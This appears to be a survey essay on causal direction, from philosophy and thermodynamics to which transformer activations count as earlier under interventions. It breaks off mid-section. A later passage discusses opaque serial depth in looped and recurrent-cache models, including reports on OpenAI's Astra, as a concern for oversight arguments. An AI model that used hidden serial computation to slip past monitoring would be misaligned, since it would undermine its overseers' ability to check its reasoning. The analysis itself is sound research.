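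The small network gives different answers under the two procedures. What would its output have been, for an input of 1, if $h_2$ had been 9 instead of 5? Intervening leaves $h_1$ at 2 and gives 3, as before. Backtracking asks which input would have produced $h_2 = 9$. Since $h_2 = h_1 + 3$, $h_1$ would have been 6, and since $h_1 = 2x$, the input would have been 3:

$$y = 10 - 9 + 6 = 7$$

Both calculations are correct, but only the first gives information about what $h_2$ contributes. The unedited network outputs 7 for every input, so backtracking always gives 7 and $h_2$ never appears to matter. Backtracking can therefore make a real cause look irrelevant, as well as make a non-cause look like a cause, as it did with the barometer.

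Backtracking sometimes agrees with intervening. Suppose the 3 in the second equation were a second input $z$, so that $h_2 = h_1 + z$. Then $h_2$ could be 9 because $x = 3$ and $z = 3$, which gives an output of 7, or because $x = 1$ and $z = 7$, which gives 3, the same as the intervention. Both inputs could also change, for example to $x = 2$ and $z = 5$, which gives 5. *Deep Backtracking Counterfactuals for Causally Compliant Explanations* (2023) looks for small changes to the background conditions, but which change is smallest depends on how one measures size.

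According to *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025), one can move smoothly from allowing backtracking to forbidding it by holding the right set of variables fixed. The difficulty is choosing the set. In the original network with one input, suppose we hold $x$ at 1 and still require $h_2$ to be 9. No unedited run has these values, so at least one equation has to fail, and there are two ways to get by with only one failure:

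| Case | $x$ | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | $y$ | Equation that fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual run | 1 | 2 | 5 | 7 | none |
| Backtrack to the input | 3 | 6 | 9 | 7 | none |
| Hold $x$, break the equation for $h_2$ | 1 | 2 | 9 | 3 | $h_2 = h_1 + 3$ |
| Hold $x$, break the equation for $h_1$ | 1 | 6 | 9 | 7 | $h_1 = 2x$ |

The last two rows are equally similar to the actual run by any simple count, since each breaks one equation and changes one value besides $h_2$, by 4. Lewis could appeal to the many traces that an event leaves in the physical world, but these three equations contain no such traces. To prefer the row with an output of 3, we have to hold $h_1$ fixed as well as $x$, and the reason for doing so is that $h_1$ is a cause of $h_2$ and not an effect. So breaking an arrow excludes backtracking only if we already know the arrow's direction.

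### Direction from independence

*Flagpoles anyone?* is Woodward's attempt to say what in the world supports judgements of causal direction. Its title comes from an old puzzle about explanation. A flagpole of height $H$ casts a shadow of length $S$ when the sun is at an angle $A$ above the ground:

$$S = \frac{H}{\tan A}$$

Any two of a flagpole's height, its shadow's length and the sun's angle determine the third, yet the height explains the shadow's length but not the reverse. The philosopher Carl Hempel attributed this preference to human psychology. Woodward thinks it has an objective basis, based largely on two kinds of independence.

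One way to tell cause from effect without appealing to time is to assume that causes with no causal connection to each other are statistically independent. Suppose someone measures the shadows of a 10-metre pole and a 20-metre pole at two sun angles. The shadows are 10 and 20 metres long when the sun is at 45 degrees, and 20 and 40 metres long when it is at about 27 degrees. In these measurements, the pole's height is independent of the sun's angle, but the shadow's length is correlated with both. If the only options are that height and angle cause the shadow or that shadow and angle cause the height, this pattern favours the first. Under the second, the shadow and the sun's angle would be unconnected causes that happened to change together in exactly the way that keeps each pole's height constant.

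Woodward also describes this in interventionist terms. The sun's movement acts as a soft intervention on the shadow. It changes the shadow but not the pole's height, so the shadow doesn't cause the pole's height. We can conclude this without performing an experiment or knowing whether the pole came before its shadow.

The causal direction can even reverse while the equation stays the same. The pressure, volume and temperature of a gas obey $PV = nRT$. If the gas is in a rigid container in a heat bath, the container sets the volume and the bath sets the temperature, so volume and temperature cause the pressure. If the container instead has a movable piston with a weight on top, the weight sets the pressure, and pressure and temperature cause the volume. Volume and temperature would be uncorrelated across many rigid containers, as would pressure and temperature across many weighted pistons.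 This answers Hitchcock better than the possibility constraint does by itself. Causal direction comes from what is fixed and what is free to vary in a particular system, not from the equation, which is why the equation can be solved either way.

The other kind of independence is between a cause and the mechanism it feeds. If X causes Y, the way Y responds to X should stay the same when values of X become more or less common. Suppose a disease produces a symptom in 80% of the people who have it, and 20% of the people without the disease have the symptom anyway. By Bayes' theorem, the share of people with the symptom who have the disease is

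$$P(\text{disease} \mid \text{symptom}) = \frac{0.8\,p}{0.8\,p + 0.2\,(1-p)}$$

where $p$ is the share of the population with the disease. This is 80% when half the population has the disease, but only about 31% when a tenth does. The probability of the symptom given the disease stayed at 80% throughout. The relation that stays stable runs from disease to symptom, which suggests that the causation does too.

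The economist Kevin Hoover applied this kind of reasoning to money and prices, which are correlated. If the money supply causes the price level, the way prices depend on money should stay the same when the central bank changes its policy on the money supply. Hoover found that it didn't, and found evidence that prices affect the money supply instead.

Machine-learning researchers have built related methods that need only a single set of observations and don't use time order. One kind fits $Y$ as a function of $X$ plus noise, then $X$ as a function of $Y$ plus noise, and picks the direction in which the noise is independent of the supposed cause. Applied to altitudes and rainfall in Germany, it correctly identifies altitude as the cause. Woodward reports accuracies of around 70 to 80% on many datasets where people already agree on the direction, compared with 50% for guessing. The methods can't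 determine the direction when the relation is linear and the variables have bell-curve distributions, because both directions fit equally well.

The small network provides even less information for telling cause from effect, because all of its values depend on a single input. Whether trained networks satisfy the independence conditions is a separate question.

### Evidence of direction, or its basis?

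Elliott and Lange (2022), in *Running it up the flagpole to see if anyone salutes*, object mainly to the idea that causal direction is based on these independence relations, though they accept that the relations can be evidence of it. If someone blew up flagpoles over the course of a day, and height happened to be correlated with the sun's angle among the poles anyone observed, the poles would still cause their shadows.

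Elliott and Lange's other example is an imaginary world with two kinds of particle, p-ons and q-ons. Every ten seconds a p-on may appear spontaneously in one place and a q-on in another. The laws make the two chances rise and fall together, although neither particle causes the other and they have no common cause. The particles then deflect others nearby. Unconnected causes are statistically dependent in this world, but it still seems clear that the particles cause the deflections. They add that an interventionist should look for the source of causal direction in whatever makes it true that intervening on fire would change the smoke but intervening on smoke wouldn't change the fire. Correlations between unconnected causes don't seem to affect that.

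Woodward (2022), in *Responses*, answers the flagpole case by separating probabilities from observed frequencies. Ten fair coins can all come up heads even though the tosses are independent. Similarly, if the correlation between height and angle among the flagpoles was a coincidence, the two were still probabilistically independent, and otherwise there was a real dependence between them. Woodward also assumes that the observations are representative of a larger population. If someone chose which poles to blow up in order to create the correlation, the remaining poles would not be a representative sample, so the correlation would not refute the principle.

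He is less willing to engage with the p-ons. He argues that human thinking about causes developed in a world where unconnected things are mostly independent, and may not apply at all in a world where this systematically fails. He also thinks that arguments from imagined worlds prove too much. Someone could just as well imagine a world in which Y changes by coincidence whenever anyone intervenes on X, and then conclude that intervention has nothing to do with causation.

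The reply about flagpoles succeeds. The reply about particles is weaker, because Elliott and Lange's world violates the condition in only one place and is otherwise ordinary. It's hard to believe that this one violation would leave us unable to say what deflected what. So causal direction probably doesn't consist in independence, though Woodward never claimed that it does. He calls the independence conditions part of the "worldly infrastructure" that makes causal reasoning work, and doubts that there is a clear further question about what direction consists in. Elliott and Lange think there is one, and that he needs to answer it to refute philosophers such as Huw Price, who trace causal direction to our perspective as agents.

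Woodward insists that we can't reach a causal conclusion without causal assumptions, and he quotes Nancy Cartwright's slogan "no causes in, no causes out". To infer that height causes shadow, we had to make the causal assumptions that there were only two candidate structures and no hidden common cause. Like the possibility constraint, independence can therefore extend our causal knowledge without appealing to time, but it can't supply all of it.

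### The case for putting time back

*The Case for Time in Causal DAGs* (Reisach, Weichwald and colleagues, 2025) argues that leaving time out of causal DAGs has been a mistake. A causal DAG, or directed acyclic graph, is a diagram of causal arrows in which no path leads back to its starting point. Pearl designed these graphs without time, partly to cover cases with no well-defined temporal order. The paper assumes that causes precede effects and argues that a graph without times is ambiguous.

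Suppose a causal graph has one arrow, from aspirin to headache. The arrow means that taking aspirin can change a later headache. The missing arrow from headache to aspirin is harder to interpret. It may mean that the graph covers only aspirin taken before someone measures the headache, so the headache comes too late to affect whether the person took it. Or it may mean that giving someone a headache would never lead them to take aspirin, which is false.

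The same ambiguity affects the assumption that there are no cycles. If every measurement of one variable comes before every measurement of the other, time order rules out a cycle. If the measurements overlap in time, a cycle is possible, and ruling it out requires evidence that some of the effects don't exist. Suppose a doctor gives a patient doses of a drug at times 0 and 6 and scores the symptoms at times 4 and 10, and a researcher averages the two doses and the two scores. If the doctor adjusts the second dose in response to the first score, the average dose and the average score affect each other, and no acyclic graph can represent both effects. If the doctor fixed both doses in advance, the graph can have a single arrow from average dose to average score.

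Averaging over time can also reverse an arrow in the inferred causal graph. In another of their examples, aspirin at time 0 relieves a headache at time 2, and a headache at time 8 causes absence from work at time 10. The researcher records only the average of the two headaches. Aspirin and absence are each correlated with this average but independent of each other, so a standard algorithm for discovering causal graphs infers that absence from work causes headaches. The flagpole case has the same pattern of two independent variables that are each correlated with a third. Woodward's reasoning there was safe because he had already narrowed the options to two, one of which was correct. Without that restriction, independence can give the wrong direction. The researcher could have caught the mistake from the dates, because the absence came after both headaches.

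Reisach and colleagues assume that causes precede effects, so they don't show that time is what makes something a cause. Woodward could accept most of their argument while keeping time out of his definition. They do show that a variable with no specified time may combine several quantities whose effects run in different directions. This can happen in a language model. Within a forward pass, activations at layer 5 affect those at layer 20 and not the reverse. But the token the model outputs at the end of the pass becomes part of the next input, so layer 20 in one pass affects layer 5 in the next. A graph of text generation with one node for each layer therefore contains a cycle, which disappears when each node stands for a layer in a particular pass.

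## Why do interventions on physical systems change the future and not the past?

Someone who heats a gas at noon can change its pressure at one o'clock but not at eleven. Fernandes, in *The Temporal Asymmetry of Causation*, argues that this is a contingent fact about our world and needs an explanation. She distinguishes it from the weaker fact that if A causes B, then B doesn't cause A, which could hold even in a world where some causes come after their effects.

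David Hume made the asymmetry a matter of definition by calling the earlier of two regularly associated events the cause and the later one the effect. Price and Weslake, in *The Time-Asymmetry of Causation*, object with a lottery example. Suppose the draw took place yesterday but the result hasn't been announced. It seems absurd to do something today to make our ticket yesterday's winner. Hume's definition implies only that we couldn't call such an act a cause of the win, and if the act worked, nobody would care what to call it. Fernandes adds that people can change their conventions, as Sweden did when it switched to driving on the right, but they can't switch to making plans for last week.

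Perhaps time has a built-in direction, and each state of the world produces the next. Woodward and Fernandes both object that some physical theories allow backward causation, and Fernandes adds that the equations of general relativity have solutions in which travellers could return to their own past. Also, we could detect a built-in direction only through physical processes that differ between past and future, so we would still have to explain those processes.

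### Russell's directionality argument

The laws of physics are an obvious place to look for such a difference, but in 1913 Bertrand Russell argued that it isn't there. The law of gravitation lets astronomers calculate where the planets were as well as where they will be. The future determines the past, he wrote, "in exactly the same sense in which the past 'determines' the future". Farr and Reutlinger (2013), in *A Relic of a Bygone Age?*, set out the argument like this:

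1. If the fundamental laws of physics are causal laws, they treat the past and the future differently.
2. The fundamental laws treat the past and the future alike.
3. So the fundamental laws are not causal laws.

Take a ball that is 15 metres above the ground and rising at 10 metres per second. If we ignore air resistance and round the acceleration due to gravity to 10, its height in metres after $t$ seconds is

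$$h(t) = 15 + 10t - 5t^2$$

Setting $t = 1$ gives a height of 20 metres, the top of the flight, and setting $t = -1$ gives 0, so the ball left the ground one second ago. The same equation gives both heights, and nothing in it makes the throw the cause of the height rather than its effect.

Farr and Reutlinger think people in the debate have confused two symmetries of this law. The law is reversible, meaning that a film of the flight played backwards also shows a possible flight. It is also deterministic in both directions, meaning that the state at one moment fixes both earlier and later states. They argue that reversibility doesn't support Russell, since the flight and its reverse could each have their own causes. Determinism in both directions supports him more, because if a state fixes its past as firmly as its future, the law contains no one-way dependence that could be causation.

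Determination in both directions may not be quite enough, though. In *How causation is rooted into thermodynamics*, Carlo Rovelli (2022) mentions a rule that turns A and B into C = A and D = A + B. The rule is reversible, since A = C and B = D − C. Yet changing A changes D when the rule runs forwards, while changing D doesn't change A when it runs backwards. Rovelli says this asymmetry doesn't occur in classical or quantum mechanics, whose laws are also reversible.

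Some particle decays suggest that the fundamental laws aren't perfectly symmetric in time. Adlam (2022), in *Is There Causation in Fundamental Physics?*, reports the philosopher Hartry Field's reply that Russell's argument only requires the laws to have essentially the same character in both directions.

Russell concluded that philosophers should stop talking about causes. Farr and Reutlinger make explicit a further premise this conclusion needs, that we may believe in fundamental causes only if they appear in the fundamental laws. Even then, causation could exist without being fundamental. Fernandes points out that daffodils and pain don't appear in fundamental physics either. She recommends giving up the idea that causation is fundamental and looking for its direction in how things are arranged in time.

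### The standpoint of an agent

In *A Neglected Route to Realism about Quantum Mechanics*, Price traces the asymmetry to the people who talk about causes. He considers a photon that leaves an atom in a distant galaxy and reaches a detector on Earth, passing through one polarising filter near the atom and another near the detector. We find it natural that the photon's state between the filters depends on the distant filter, which it may have passed millions of years ago, but very strange that it might depend on the nearby one, which it will reach in a few microseconds. But if the physics is symmetric in time, which end of the journey we call the beginning is only a convention.

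Price attributes the difference to how we work out what would have happened otherwise. We keep everything before the imagined change as it was, then calculate what follows. So if we imagine turning the distant filter, the photon's state after that filter can change. Its state on the way to the nearby filter can't change when we imagine turning that one, whatever the physics, because we have chosen to keep the past fixed.

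This seems to make our inability to affect the past a mere convention, since someone could hold the future fixed instead. Price replies that we aren't free to choose which to hold fixed. We use these calculations to decide what to do, and an agent making a decision takes in information, treats it as given, compares the options and then acts. Nobody can choose to do this in reverse. Agents elsewhere in the universe might have the opposite orientation in time, and they would hold fixed what we call the future. Price and Weslake compare the distinction between cause and effect to that between the left and right sides of a street, which depends on which way one is facing.

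The main objection is that causal relations don't seem to depend on anyone's standpoint. Meteorites made craters on the moon long before anyone existed to deliberate about them. DeWitt argues that human concerns can determine which relations we pick out as causes while the relations themselves remain objective.

We also need to explain why every agent we know of deliberates in the same direction. Price thinks the explanation probably lies in thermodynamics. Fernandes argues in her doctoral thesis that deliberation comes before decision because of an asymmetry in what agents can know, which statistical physics can explain without reference to causes.

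### The stone and the pond

Thermodynamics describes processes that do have a direction. Moving objects slow down and their energy turns into heat, which physicists call dissipation. Heat flows from hot things to cold ones. A quantity called entropy rises whenever this happens. If 1,200 joules of heat flow from a body at 400 kelvin to one at 300 kelvin, the total change in entropy is

$$\Delta S = \frac{1200}{300} - \frac{1200}{400} = 4 - 3 = 1 \text{ joule per kelvin}$$

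The reverse flow would lower entropy by the same amount, and we never see it happen by itself. Rovelli argues that causation has a direction in time only because of this one-way rise in entropy.

His example is a stone that falls into a quiet pond. Rings spread out from the point of impact and fade as their energy turns into heat. The laws of mechanics alone don't determine what would have happened to the pond if the stone hadn't fallen. We also have to specify the state of the water at some time.

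Suppose we keep the pond's past the same but remove the stone. The water was still before the moment of impact, and it stays still afterwards.

Suppose instead that we keep the pond's future the same. Rings still spread out from the same point, but no stone made them. When we calculate backwards, we find that the water must already have been moving in exactly the way needed to produce them. For instance, rings might have travelled inwards from the banks, met at that point and spread out again.

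Mechanics allows both histories, but the one with rings and no stone requires dissipation to run backwards, with heat scattered through the water gathering into orderly waves. We never observe this, so we reject that history and conclude that the stone changed what came after it. Rovelli's *Princeton seminars on physics and philosophy* (2024) presents this as the link to entropy that Lewis regretted being unable to find for his own account.

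The argument requires the stone to be far out of equilibrium with the water. A 100-gram stone landing at 5 metres per second has 1.25 joules of kinetic energy, about $3 \times 10^{20}$ times $kT$, the typical scale of a molecule's thermal energy. If the stone had only about as much energy as a molecule, the random motion of the water would make its impact undetectable in either direction of time.

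Two idealised stones can also collide and bounce apart without dissipating energy. Suppose their velocities are $v_1$ and $v_2$ before the collision and $w_1$ and $w_2$ after it. Without the collision, the stones could have had $v_1$ and $v_2$ all along, or $w_1$ and $w_2$ all along, and both histories are equally plausible. Yet we still say the collision caused the later velocities.

Like Price, Rovelli explains this by our own orientation in time, but he also gives a physical account of that orientation. We know the past through traces, such as footprints and memories, and both making a trace and making a choice involve dissipation. When an agent chooses, the same large-scale past can lead to either of two large-scale futures. Which one occurs is new information at that scale, and Rovelli argues that producing it requires a rise in entropy.

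This explains why all agents have the same orientation in time, but it doesn't remove the need to refer to agents. Price had objected that dissipation is a statistical, large-scale phenomenon, so it gives little support to our judgements about a single photon. Rovelli in effect concedes this in his treatment of the colliding stones. In a reply to Jenann Ismael, Price argues that her account must include the time-asymmetry of agents to explain why we can't affect the past. Fernandes similarly holds that statistical accounts need deliberation to explain why the relations they call causal should matter to us.

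Wayne Myrvold's remarks in *Summary of the parallel session HR3* (2022) suggest a different objection, that Rovelli has the order of explanation backwards. Myrvold says we can explain why systems settle into equilibrium without any hypothesis about the past, by using conditions closely related to causality. In his view, the notion of explanation is itself asymmetric in time. If he is right, we can't derive causal direction from thermodynamics, because we already rely on something like causal direction when we explain thermodynamics. This is a problem for Rovelli's claim that entropy is the only source of that direction. The pond example still holds, because it requires only that dissipation runs one way, whatever the explanation.

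### Running the world backwards

If causal direction depends on rising entropy, then reversing the whole history of the world might reverse cause and effect. Price accepts this, and has argued that intelligent creatures in a region of falling entropy would have a reversed sense of time and a causal direction opposite to ours.

Farr (2016), in *Causation and Time Reversal*, argues that reversing time would leave causal order the same. He starts with two ideal billiard balls on a frictionless table. The left ball rolls into the right one and stops, and the right one rolls away. In reverse, the right ball rolls into the left one and stops. Nothing about the collision favours either order. If the world contained only these two balls, he thinks there might be no fact about which movement caused the other.

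In a real snooker shot, the player's cue hits the white ball, the white ball hits a red one, and friction slows the red ball to a stop. In reverse, heat in the cloth and incoming air molecules combine to set the red ball moving. Sound waves converge on it just as it reaches the white ball, which then comes to rest against the cue. If this reversed sequence were the causal order, many events would be coordinated without a common cause. The statistical patterns that researchers use to infer causes therefore favour the ordinary story, in which the player's stroke moves the balls, whichever way the events are described.

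Farr therefore regards the reversed history as the same world described in the opposite order, much as one can list the stations on a railway line from either end. The causal order stays the same because only the description has changed. A drawback is that velocity and momentum change direction between the two descriptions. If both describe the same facts, then either a ball's velocity isn't a causal property, or it has a direction only relative to the ball's wider causal surroundings.

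In *The Fate of Causal Structure under Time Reversal*, Williams (2022) thinks this consequence is unacceptable, because magnetic fields and electron spin also change under time reversal and many physical explanations rely on them. He treats the reversed history as a different world, where eggs unscramble and cream separates from coffee. In his view, if we apply our causal concepts to that world, we should conclude that it contains no causal relations, rather than reversed or unchanged ones.

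His argument starts with the microstate of a system, the exact position and momentum of every particle in it. A vast number of microstates have the same temperature and pressure. If the system isn't yet in equilibrium, entropy will rise from almost all of these microstates and fall from a tiny fraction. These exceptional microstates are scattered thinly among the others, so even a slight change to a few particles almost certainly turns one into an ordinary microstate. A world where entropy always falls must be in an exceptional microstate at every moment.

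For example, the opening shot in snooker still scatters the reds if the white ball hits the triangle a millimetre off its line. But for the fifteen scattered reds to roll back into a triangle and stop, each needs almost exactly the right position and velocity, and a small error in one of them can spoil the result.

Suppose someone in the reversed world opens a window. This moves a huge number of molecules in the glass. Air molecules that would have hit the glass miss it, and others have collisions they would not have had. The coordination near the window breaks down, and entropy there starts to rise. At the edge of the disrupted region, particles collide with their neighbours and disrupt them too, so the region grows. Given enough time, entropy is rising everywhere.

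Changing the temperature of a gas disturbs far more particles than it takes to break the coordination that keeps entropy falling in a reversed world. Any such intervention would turn that world into an ordinary one, so Williams concludes that an interventionist claim like "temperature causes pressure" can't be meaningful there.

The argument works better against stable causal relations than against effects of every kind. Opening the window arguably has a very large effect, but nearly any other disturbance would also end the fall in entropy. While entropy is falling, no particular quantity depends on another reliably enough for someone to use the relation to control anything.

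Williams also uses this fragility against Price, who assumed that a world of falling entropy needs no more fine-tuning than ours. Our world needed a special beginning with very low entropy, but almost any microstate with that entropy would have worked, even under slightly different laws. The reversed world needs an exact microstate matched to the exact laws, and a tiny change in the strength of a force would ruin the match. Both of Woodward's independence conditions fail there. Williams therefore prefers the more cautious conclusion that we can't judge whether such a world contains causes, because we developed our causal concepts in a world where those conditions usually hold.

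Williams and Farr disagree about what to hold fixed when we imagine opening the window, the same question that arose with the pond. Williams holds fixed the reversed world's own past, where entropy is high, so opening the window disrupts the orderly future that would have followed. On Farr's view, that "past" is our future under another description. It would then make more sense to hold the low-entropy end fixed, and the disturbance would spread towards high entropy, as it does when we open a window in our world.

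### What the asymmetry supplies to an experimenter

In an ordinary laboratory, the apparatus and the experimenter share the same direction in time, so the experimenter can rely on the asymmetry without settling where it comes from. It supplies:

- A fixed past. An experimenter can measure the starting conditions, make a change and trust that the change hasn't altered those conditions retroactively. She also needs reliable records of them. Rovelli argues that without dissipation a record would tell her nothing, because every combination of record and measured system would be equally likely.
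- An independent source for the manipulation. The result comes after the experimenter's choice, so it can't have influenced that choice. Something earlier could still have influenced both, as the air pressure did in the barometer example for M3. Norsen and Price (2021), in *Lapsing Quickly into Fatalism*, discuss the suggestion that a hidden common cause fixes both the settings that physicists choose in quantum experiments and the properties of the particles they measure. Price agrees with the physicists Shimony, Clauser and Horne that this kind of suspicion would undermine all experiments. Experimenters therefore assume that a coin toss, for example, is unrelated to the state of whatever they are testing. This is usually safe in our world, but it wouldn't be in a world of falling entropy, where unconnected particles move in concert.
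- No loops from effect back to cause. Suppose a lamp were on at noon only if someone set a switch to "on" at one o'clock. A person could see the lamp lit and then set the switch to "off", which is a contradiction. This can't happen if effects always come later. Feedback is still possible, as between the doctor's doses and the patient's symptoms, but each effect comes later than its cause. Price, following the philosopher Michael Dummett, points out that even backward causation would avoid the contradiction if nobody could find out about the effect before choosing the setting it depends on.

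## In what sense is one activation earlier than another?

An experimenter who edits an activation relies on everything before the edit staying the same. In a transformer, "before" can mean three things. In the dependence order, an activation comes before any activation computed from it. In the execution order, it comes before any activation the hardware computes later. Activations also follow the order of the text, because each one belongs to a token.

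### The dependence rule

Geiger and colleagues derive dependence from the equations. An activation Y is a parent of X if, for some fixed setting of everything else, changing Y changes the value that X's equation gives. X depends indirectly on Y if a chain of parents leads from Y to X. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) makes this order part of its definition of a causal model. The order is partial, so in some pairs neither activation is earlier than the other.

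In a transformer with causal masking, the residual stream at position $t$ after layer $l$ can affect the stream at position $t'$ after layer $l'$ only if

$$l' > l \quad \text{and} \quad t' \geq t$$

An activation can affect only activations in higher layers, at the same position or later ones. Two activations in the same layer never affect each other, even if one is at an earlier position. This holds within a single forward pass, so experiments that copy a later layer's activation into an earlier layer need a second pass.

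### Three tokens and two layers

Suppose the tokens are the numbers 1, 2 and 3, and each layer adds up the numbers from the layer below at the same position and all earlier ones:

$$z_t^l = z_1^{l-1} + \dots + z_t^{l-1}$$

Layer 1 then contains 1, 3 and 6, and layer 2 contains 1, 4 and 10. The last number, 10, is the output.

Hardware commonly runs a two-layer transformer in one of two ways. If the whole prompt is available at the start, it can compute layer 1 at every position in parallel, then layer 2 at every position. It can also take one token at a time through both layers, storing each position's keys and values in a KV cache so that later positions can reuse them.

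| Activation | Value | Step when parallel | Step when token by token | Activations it affects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position 1, layer 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | all of layer 2 |
| Position 2, layer 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | layer 2 at positions 2 and 3 |
| Position 3, layer 1 | 6 | 1 | 5 | layer 2 at position 3 |
| Position 1, layer 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | none |
| Position 2, layer 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 | none |
| Position 3, layer 2 | 10 | 2 | 6 | none |

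The activations at position 3, layer 1 and position 1, layer 2 don't affect each other, regardless of which is computed first. The parallel run computes position 3, layer 1 first, while the token-by-token run computes position 1, layer 2 first. Setting position 3, layer 1 to 100 raises the output to 104 but leaves position 1, layer 2 at 1, even in the parallel run, which computes position 1, layer 2 afterward. Setting position 1, layer 2 to 100 changes no other activation, although it comes earlier in the text and, in the token-by-token run, is computed earlier too.

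Any schedule that computes each activation once has to compute it after the activations it depends on. Someone working by hand could still compute these six numbers one at a time in 57 different orders, and would get 10 every time. So the dependence order, rather than the schedule, keeps the starting conditions fixed during an edit.

### Rounding

The two schedules give slightly different results on real hardware because computers round. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first and then adds the 8 to 1,000, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010.

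Chodavarapu and Xu (2026), in *The Illusion of Equivalence*, compared generation from stored keys and values with generation that recomputes them at each step. In three language models using 16-bit numbers, the two methods produced different text for every maths problem tested. With 32-bit numbers, no token changed.

Lorup (2026), in *Stage-Replay Divergence Follows the KV Cache*, gave a 14-billion-parameter model the same tokens either in one parallel pass or one at a time, then let it continue. With 16-bit numbers, 166 of 200 continuations differed, typically starting about 88 tokens in. Accuracy hardly changed (95 correct answers against 93), but 20 answers switched between right and wrong. With 32-bit numbers, none of the 200 continuations differed. Lorup then swapped the stored keys and values (the KV cache) between the two runs. In all 67 divergent cases tested this way, across two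 versions of the model, the continuation followed the swapped-in cache.

Execution order therefore has some influence on the output, but the dependence rule still holds for each schedule. The two schedules add the same numbers in different orders, so with rounding they compute slightly different functions. A researcher might save activations while a model writes, then patch them into a single parallel pass over the finished text. Some of the change in the output could then come from the switch in schedule. Repeating the parallel pass wouldn't reveal this, because in Lorup's tests each method reproduced its own results exactly. The researcher needs to compare the edited run with an unedited run that uses the same schedule.

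### Tokens the model chooses and tokens it receives

In the three-token example, the top layer affects no other activation. But when the model writes the next token itself, the top layer at position 3 determines the token at position 4, and so affects every layer there. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) represents text generation as a chain of copies of the transformer, one for each new token.

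Suppose the model chooses 1 as its next token if the output is odd and 2 if it is even. The output at position 3 is 10, so the next token is 2, and position 4 has 8 in layer 1 and 18 in layer 2. Setting the top layer at position 3 to 11 changes the next token to 1, which lowers layer 1 at position 4 to 7. Setting it to 12 has no effect on position 4, because the model still chooses 2. An edit to the top layer affects later positions only if it changes the chosen token.

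If the fourth token comes from outside the model, neither edit affects position 4. This happens when the token is part of the prompt or when a researcher uses teacher forcing, which means feeding the model a fixed text regardless of what it would have written.

Lower layers have two routes to later positions, one through attention and one through the chosen token. Setting layer 1 at position 3 to 7 instead of 6 gives:

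| Fourth token | Output at position 3 | Token used | Layer 2 at position 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 10 | 2 | 18 |
| Edit, token supplied as 2 | 11 | 2 | 19 |
| Edit, model chooses token | 11 | 1 | 18 |

The edit adds 1 through attention. When the model chooses the token, the edit also subtracts 1 through that choice, so the two cancel. Steering a model while it writes measures both routes together, but patching a fixed prompt and reading the next-token scores leaves out the route through the token.

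The activations don't show whether the model generated the text or was fed it. In twelve trials, Lorup let the model write some text, then fed it the same text one token at a time. The stored keys and values matched exactly, but an edit to the top layer could have changed the next token only in the first run. The causal graph therefore depends on how someone runs the network as well as on its weights.

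### Attention in both directions

Some transformers have no causal mask, so attention at each position can draw on the whole text. An activation in such a network can therefore affect every position in the layers above it, including the positions of earlier words. Sun and Toneva built six of these transformers by hand, each of which checks whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10.

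If every position in the three-token example added up all three numbers in the layer below, layer 1 would contain 6, 6 and 6, and layer 2 would contain 18, 18 and 18. Changing the last token would change the activations at the first position. Influence would still only go up through the layers, so there would be no cycle. But the token-by-token schedule would no longer work, since each new token would change the activations at all earlier positions. The hardware would have to finish layer 1 before starting layer 2, which would reduce the 57 possible orders to 36.

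### Layers in a loop

A looped transformer runs the same block of layers several times before it produces a token. Layer 20 in the first loop then feeds layer 5 in the second, so layer number gives the order only within a loop. Numbering the loops as well restores the order across them. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) counts the depth of such a network as the depth of the block times the number of loops, so 60 layers run twice are about as deep as 120 ordinary layers. A hook on layer 5 runs in every loop, so it edits several activations instead of one unless it counts the loops.

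Other designs send the top layer's vector back to the bottom in place of a token. Sheffield and colleagues give the example of Meta's COCONUT, where each vector sent back lengthens the longest chain of computation. In these designs, any change to the top layer can affect later positions, even one too small to change the token. In the toy model, raising the output from 10 to 12 would affect position 4.

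*Recurrent KV-cache sharing may undermine the bounded-depth argument* (MBaert, 2026) describes looped models that share stored keys and values between loops. In some of them, an early loop at one token can use the deepest values stored for previous tokens. Suppose the two layers of the three-token example are two loops of this kind. Position 1 in loop 2 can now affect position 3 in loop 1, whereas previously the two had no order. Influence still never runs to an earlier position, so there is no cycle, but the hardware has to finish position 1 before it starts position 3. The dependence rule for ordinary transformers fails here because information passes from higher layers to lower ones without going through a token.

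This may already matter for a leading model, OpenAI's Astra. *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?* (Kahn, 2026) covers reports that Astra has looped layers. Sheffield and colleagues quote OpenAI's chief scientist as replying that the depth of its computation graph is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. MBaert points out that it's unclear from this reply whether the figure is for one token or a whole answer, or how the model shares stored values. Without that information, outsiders can't write down Astra's dependence rule.

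### Text that settles all at once

A diffusion language model drafts a whole block of text and revises it repeatedly. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) studies one from Google DeepMind. The model starts with a block of random tokens, called a canvas, and each revision is a forward pass with attention in both directions. Each pass gives the next one a new set of tokens and, for each position, a vector that averages the possible tokens, weighted by their probabilities. The model makes up to 48 passes, though 12 to 16 are usually enough.

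Engels and colleagues asked the model how many square numbers there are between 400 and 800, with the answer first and the reasoning afterwards. After a few passes, its best guess was 9. Over the next three passes, it filled in the reasoning, including the square roots of 400 and 800, and changed the answer to 8. Although the answer comes before the reasoning in the text, the final answer could depend on earlier drafts of the reasoning. An ordinary language model can't do this, because it can't change its answer once it has started writing the reasoning.

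In another test, the model had to continue a number sequence but write "Gold" in place of any final digit 3. Sometimes it wrote the 3, worked out the following numbers, and then replaced the 3 with "Gold". Engels and colleagues describe the 3 as causally necessary for the later numbers, though it doesn't appear in the finished text. Their evidence is the order in which the model's predictions changed. An intervention would test the claim more directly, such as overwriting the 3 in one draft and checking whether the next numbers change.

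Two positions in a canvas can affect each other, so a causal graph with one variable per position would have a cycle. Using a separate variable for each position at each pass removes the cycle, because each draft depends only on the previous one. When an answer needs more than one canvas, the model finishes each canvas before starting the next, so dependence between canvases follows the order of the text.

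### Networks that settle into an equilibrium

An equilibrium network replaces the stack of layers with equations that its activations have to satisfy all at once. Take two activations, $u$ and $v$, and an input $x$:

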